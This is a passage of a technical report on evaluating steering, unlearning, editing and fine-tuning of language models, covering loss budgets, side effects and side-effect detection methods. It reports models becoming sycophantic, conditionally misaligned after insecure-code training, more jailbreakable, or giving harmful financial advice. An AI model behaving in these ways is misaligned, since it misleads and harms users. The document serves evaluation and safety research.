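1. Build a steering vector from one set of examples.
2. Use a second set to find the layer where steering changes the behaviour most.
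3. Try zero and four other strengths at that layer. At each strength, compare the steered model with the unsteered one on about 4,400 questions from three benchmarks, covering general knowledge (MMLU), science (ARC-Challenge) and common sense (HellaSwag).
4. Discard any strength that might lower accuracy on any benchmark by more than a fixed loss budget. Of those left, choose the one that changes the behaviour most.
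5. Freeze the layer and the strength, then test the behaviour and the benchmarks again on new questions.

The loss budget is a non-inferiority margin. A strength passes step 4 only if the 95% confidence interval rules out a loss larger than the budget on every benchmark. Strength zero always passes, because its difference from the unsteered model is zero. If no other strength passes, the result is no steering. In the final test, a strength must meet the same condition on the new questions and change the behaviour in the intended direction, again with 95% confidence. When a strength failed this test, Raj did not try another.

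| Loss budget | Chose no steering | Chose some steering | Passed the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 32 | 24 | 9 |
| 3 points | 1 | 55 | 40 |
| 5 points | 0 | 56 | 43 |

Steering affected behaviour almost as much on the new questions as on the selection questions. Across all the settings chosen, it raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.5 percentage points on the selection questions and 12.4 on the new ones. With the 1-point budget, all 15 failures came from the benchmarks. A developer who returned to the unsteered model after every failure would have steered in only 9 of the 56 cases with that budget, and in 40 with the 3-point budget.

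Raj cautions that the low pass rate at 1 point may partly reflect the number of questions rather than real losses. Suppose steering changes 4% of a model's answers, half for the better and half for the worse. Accuracy stays the same, but on 1,500 questions the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.04/1,500) = 1.0 point

so this harmless intervention would fail a 1-point budget about half the time. Giving it a 90% chance of passing would take about 4,200 questions per benchmark, compared with about 470 for a 3-point budget. Selection probably played a part as well. Some strengths will have scraped through step 4 by luck, and the luck would not have carried over to new questions.

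### Harm outside the three benchmarks

Raj then tested the settings chosen with the 3-point budget on tasks that had not been used to choose them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell by an average of 10.24 points, more than three times the budget. Perplexity on encyclopaedia text rose by an average of 6.6%.

Only 14 of the 56 results were clear drops on their own, as expected from a mathematics test with only 64 problems. If steering made ten right answers wrong and four wrong answers right, for example, the score would fall by 9 points, with a margin of error of 11 points. The average of the 56 results is more reliable than the individual results, but less reliable than an average of 56 separate experiments, because all 14 results for each model used the same problems and the same unsteered answers.

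Raj also asked the models 24 open-ended questions for each of three behaviours. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 4, where a higher score means more of the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Steered to decrease it | Unsteered | Steered to increase it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

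Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Steering against hallucination apparently made the models hallucinate slightly more than no steering did. The difference of 0.22 could be chance with so few questions, but the results show no sign of the intended improvement. The format of the questions probably matters more here than their topic, since the same vectors worked in seven of eight cases on 150 two-choice questions from TruthfulQA.

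The scores leave out some of the worst answers. Llama 3.1 8B had not finished answering after 4,096 tokens on 7 of 24 questions when steered against refusal, and on 5 of 24 when steered towards hallucination. Raj removed those questions from all three columns, which keeps the comparison fair for the remaining answers. A developer deciding whether to use the vector should count the unfinished answers as failures.

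### What a reliable design needs

Every measure needs a result for the untouched model, including measures added late. Without the 1.86 in Raj's last row, the two scores of 2.08 would suggest that steering had no effect on hallucination in either direction.

Results for the untouched model can also reveal a broken test. Khan and colleagues deliberately put a bug in their training code that stopped training after one pass through the data. The model's gain on the questions it was meant to memorise fell from 31 points to 2, and the program reported no error. Without checking the model before unlearning, they would have tested how well it forgot something it had never learned. The scoring rule also needs checking on the changed model. One unlearned model got 67% on the forget set when the team compared the probabilities of the answer letters, but 90% under a lenient rule that accepted any answer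 containing the right letter, because unlearning had made the model list several letters at once.

A tester also needs to try each intervention at several strengths. Khan and colleagues ranked six unlearning methods by how much they forgot and by how close they came to the retrained reference. In one model on MMBench, the two rankings largely agreed at the lowest learning rate (rank correlation 0.87) and were exact opposites at the highest (−1.00). The method closest to the reference was different at each of the three learning rates. In knowledge editing, the number of edits is a measure of strength, and a test after 100 edits did not reveal AlphaEdit's collapse at 1,000.

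Safety tests need jailbreaks as well as plain requests, because some steering vectors did most of their damage when combined with a jailbreak. Li and colleagues paired their 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones, which reveal whether a model refuses too much. Their judge could mark an answer as incomprehensible, so a model whose output had broken down would not count as safe.

After any further training, the tester should add cues from the training data to the test prompts. Dubiński and colleagues re-examined a training set in which users ask for insecure code for educational purposes. Its creators had found no broader misalignment in models trained on it, but Dubiński and colleagues found significant misalignment in GPT-4.1 when the test prompts also mentioned an educational purpose. Developers can write such prompts easily if they know what is in their training data. Otherwise, they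 will have to guess which cues to include.

If people will use the model in other languages, each language needs its own untouched baseline, since the model may have been worse in some of them to begin with. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* handles this by calculating

retention = average gain over the unsteered model in four other languages / gain in English

where the gain is in a combined score for the target concept, relevance and fluency. On the smaller Gemma 2 model, retention was 1.00 for prompting, 0.92 for A-PSR, 0.57 for HyperSteer and 0.43 for a method called FLAS. FLAS lost more than half of its target effect outside English, while HyperSteer kept the effect but did more damage. The tester therefore has to report the parts of the score as well as the ratio. A surprising result in one language also needs repeating on another model, as Fukui did with the Japanese reversal, which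 turned out to be specific to Llama.

Free-form answers need a judge that isn't told which version wrote them. Raj hid both the model's name and the steering condition from the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol. This keeps the judge from favouring the version that is supposed to be better, but the scores may still be inaccurate, and Raj did not check them against human ratings.

Finally, the developer needs to decide what would make it reject the intervention before seeing any results. With the GPT-4o update, OpenAI weighed good scores against its testers' doubts only after it had seen both. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, calls overruling the testers the biggest mistake. A useful rule would name the measures and say how much worse the model may do on each. The developer would keep the unchanged model if any result fell outside its limit or the results were inconclusive.

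The rule also has to limit retries. If an intervention's true loss is exactly at the margin, it has a 2.5% chance of passing one test. A developer who makes ten such attempts, each with new questions, has a 1 − 0.975¹⁰ = 22% chance of at least one pass. Reusing the same questions is worse, because the developer gradually tunes the model to them.

### Matching past failures to cheap tests

The table below gives the design that would probably have exposed each failure with the fewest runs. A run is one answer to one prompt by one version of the model, and the totals include runs of the untouched model. The totals are rough estimates and assume a failure about as large as the documented one.

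| Documented failure | What looked fine | Cheapest design | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON vector led to harmful answers | More valid JSON | 100 plain harmful requests | 200 |
| Vector against over-refusal made jailbreaks more effective | Safety on plain requests | 100 harmful requests with a jailbreak | 200 |
| Steering against hallucination failed in free-form answers | Two-choice questions | 200 open questions, judged blind | 400 |
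| 1,000 edits left models guessing | Edit success of 100% | 100 general-knowledge questions after the last edit | 200 |
| Detoxifying edit ruined ordinary answers | 99% safe replies | 50 ordinary requests | 100 |
| Unlearning damaged knowledge of computer security | Scores on other subjects | 100 harmless computer security questions | 200 |
| Unlearned models were no closer to the retrained one | Lower forget score | 100 forget and 100 retain questions, with a retrained reference | 600, plus one training run |
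| Diluted insecure code left conditional misalignment | Eight standard questions | The same questions with a coding cue, ten answers each | 160 |
| "Helpful" data made a healthy Qwen model worse | The label on the data | 26 varied prompts, 25 answers each | 1,300 |
| Safety instruction may have backfired in Japanese | Results in English | 15 group simulations with the instruction and 15 without, in Japanese | at least 4,500 |
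| GPT-4o update flattered users | A/B test | 200 prompts that invite flattery | 400 |

Testing the Qwen case requires many answers because the model misbehaved in only about 5% of them. In the Japanese case, each simulation has ten agents and 15 turns, and even 30 simulations left the result uncertain.

Most of the other tests would have taken a few hundred runs, but a tester who didn't already know what to look for would have needed more.

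### Searching for side effects nobody has thought of

Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, try to predict where side effects will appear by comparing the model's activations before and after a change. Their method, MNEME, doesn't need the data used in the intervention. They run about 200 million tokens of general text or chat through both versions and record the activations at one layer, a for the original model and a′ for the changed one. They then train a crosscoder, a network that describes both sets of activations with one shared list of features, z:

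z = TopK(encoder(a, a′))

a ≈ zD and a′ ≈ zD′

TopK keeps only the strongest features, about 100 at a time out of roughly 100,000. The matrices D and D′ turn the features back into each model's activations, and training minimises the reconstruction errors. Since so few features are active at once, each should ideally stand for a single recognisable idea.

The team then measures how strongly each feature contributes in each version. If a feature is weaker after the change, the intervention has probably suppressed what the feature stands for, or amplified it if the feature is stronger. A language model reads the texts that activate the feature most and gives it a short label for what they have in common, such as "religion". The labels of the changed features are the predicted side effects, which the team compares with the subjects or behaviours that actually changed.

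For three models that had undergone RMU unlearning, Kassem and colleagues report accuracies of 92% to 98%, compared with 47% for random guessing. The table gives their other results. In the "GPT-4o's guess" column, GPT-4o used only the subject of the fine-tuning to pick likely side effects.

| Change to the model | Predicted side effect | MNEME | GPT-4o's guess | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on insecure code | Lost abilities | 92.2% | 46.2% | 50.0% |
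| Training on insecure code | Misaligned behaviour | 68.2% | 27.9% | 49.7% |
| Training on ten examples of total obedience | Harmful answers | 82.2% | 37.1% | 48.7% |
| Training on ordinary instructions | Harmful answers | 92.9% | 94.1% | 49.9% |

These figures are less impressive than they look. In the last three rows, MNEME's accuracy and related scores are consistent only if every item in the test was a real side effect. A method that predicted every possible side effect would have scored 100%, so these rows don't measure false alarms. In the first row, 91.5% of MNEME's predictions were right, it found 63.0% of the real side effects, and its accuracy was 92.2%. Together, these figures imply that only about 18% of the items were real side effects. Predicting no side effects would then have been about 82% accurate, which is a much harder baseline to beat than random guessing. The other two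 scores in that row fit a test made up entirely of real side effects, so the comparison may not be like for like.

The paper is also inconsistent about its main results. The introduction gives 50% for misaligned behaviour, but the results table gives 68.2%. On ordinary instructions, asking GPT-4o worked slightly better than MNEME.

The method may miss subtle changes. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which proposes a successor, argues that existing crosscoders are not sensitive enough to detect the small shifts that narrow fine-tuning causes. Kassem and colleagues add that MNEME finds correlations and cannot prove that the intervention caused a particular side effect. Developers can use it to choose what to test, but they still have to run the test on both versions.

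Comparing the two models' answers is simpler and needs no access to activations. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave two versions of a model the same 1,000 prompts from real users. A language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, software grouped similar differences, and a judge checked each suspected pattern on 500 new prompts. This worked about as well as a more complicated method based on sparse autoencoders.

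The comparison revealed that a version of Qwen trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. It also revealed a side effect that few people would have thought to test for, which was that the average answer shrank from 496 tokens to 68. The judge found the harmful advice in only 3.4% of the pairs, so a test with a few dozen prompts might well have missed it. With a Gemma model trained to assume that the user was a woman, neither method found the assumption, because the model never stated it in its answers to these prompts. Both methods found that the training had made its answers shorter and less detailed.

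### Testing for a paper and testing for release

Research papers usually make a claim about a method, so their tests need more repetitions of the intervention. Tests for a release decision need more prompts, because the decision concerns one particular model.

A reasonable minimum for a paper on steering one model would take about 8,600 runs. The final test runs the changed model once and the untouched model twice on new prompts. Comparing the two untouched runs gives a rough estimate of how many answers flip by chance.

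| Part of the test | Prompts | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between zero and three other strengths (target behaviour and general knowledge) | 800 | 3,200 |
| Target behaviour | 300 | 900 |
| General knowledge and mathematics | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Harmful requests, half with a jailbreak | 200 | 600 |
| Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones | 100 | 300 |
| Ordinary requests with free-form answers, judged blind | 100 | 300 |
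| Prompts in another language or, after training, with cues from the data | 100 | 300 |

This is less than a fifth of the number of questions that SteerScope uses for one method at one strength, so few research groups could say that it is too many to run. For an intervention that involves training, researchers should also repeat the training at least three times, which adds 1,800 runs for each extra model. A single attempt is not enough because the effect can vary. In Anand, making the same 1,000 edits to Mistral 7B in three different orders raised the average error in judging evidence by 0.047, 0.090 and 0.149. A sham is necessary only if the paper claims that the content of the intervention explains its effect.

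The minimum test would catch most of the large failures in the earlier table, but not small or rare ones. With 500 questions per ability, it can rule out a loss of about 3 points but not a loss of 1 point. If the model gives no newly harmful answers to 100 harmful requests that use a jailbreak, the true rate of such answers could still be 3%.

A fuller test before release might look like this:

| Part of the test | Prompts |
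|---|---|
| Five abilities, with 4,200 questions each for a 1-point margin | 21,000 |
| 3,000 harmful requests, each plain and with four kinds of jailbreak | 15,000 |
| 1,000 prompts in each of ten languages | 10,000 |
| 500 long conversations or tool-using tasks of 20 steps | 10,000 |
| 1,000 prompts with each of five cues from the training data | 5,000 |
| Ordinary requests, judged blind | 2,000 |
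| Total | 63,000 |

Testing the changed model once and the untouched model three times would take 252,000 runs. If none of the 3,000 plain harmful requests got a newly harmful answer, the developer could rule out a harm rate above about 0.1% on requests of that kind. A developer who expects to train the model further or publish its weights should also give both versions a few small updates and repeat the safety tests.

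For a large company, the computing cost is small. OpenAI said in 2025 that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so the whole test would need about one answer for every 2,000 weekly users. The human work costs more, because someone has to write the cues, check the translations and compare a sample of the automated judgements with human ones. The developer should also keep the untouched model ready to go back into service, since OpenAI needed its own three days after completing the GPT-4o release.
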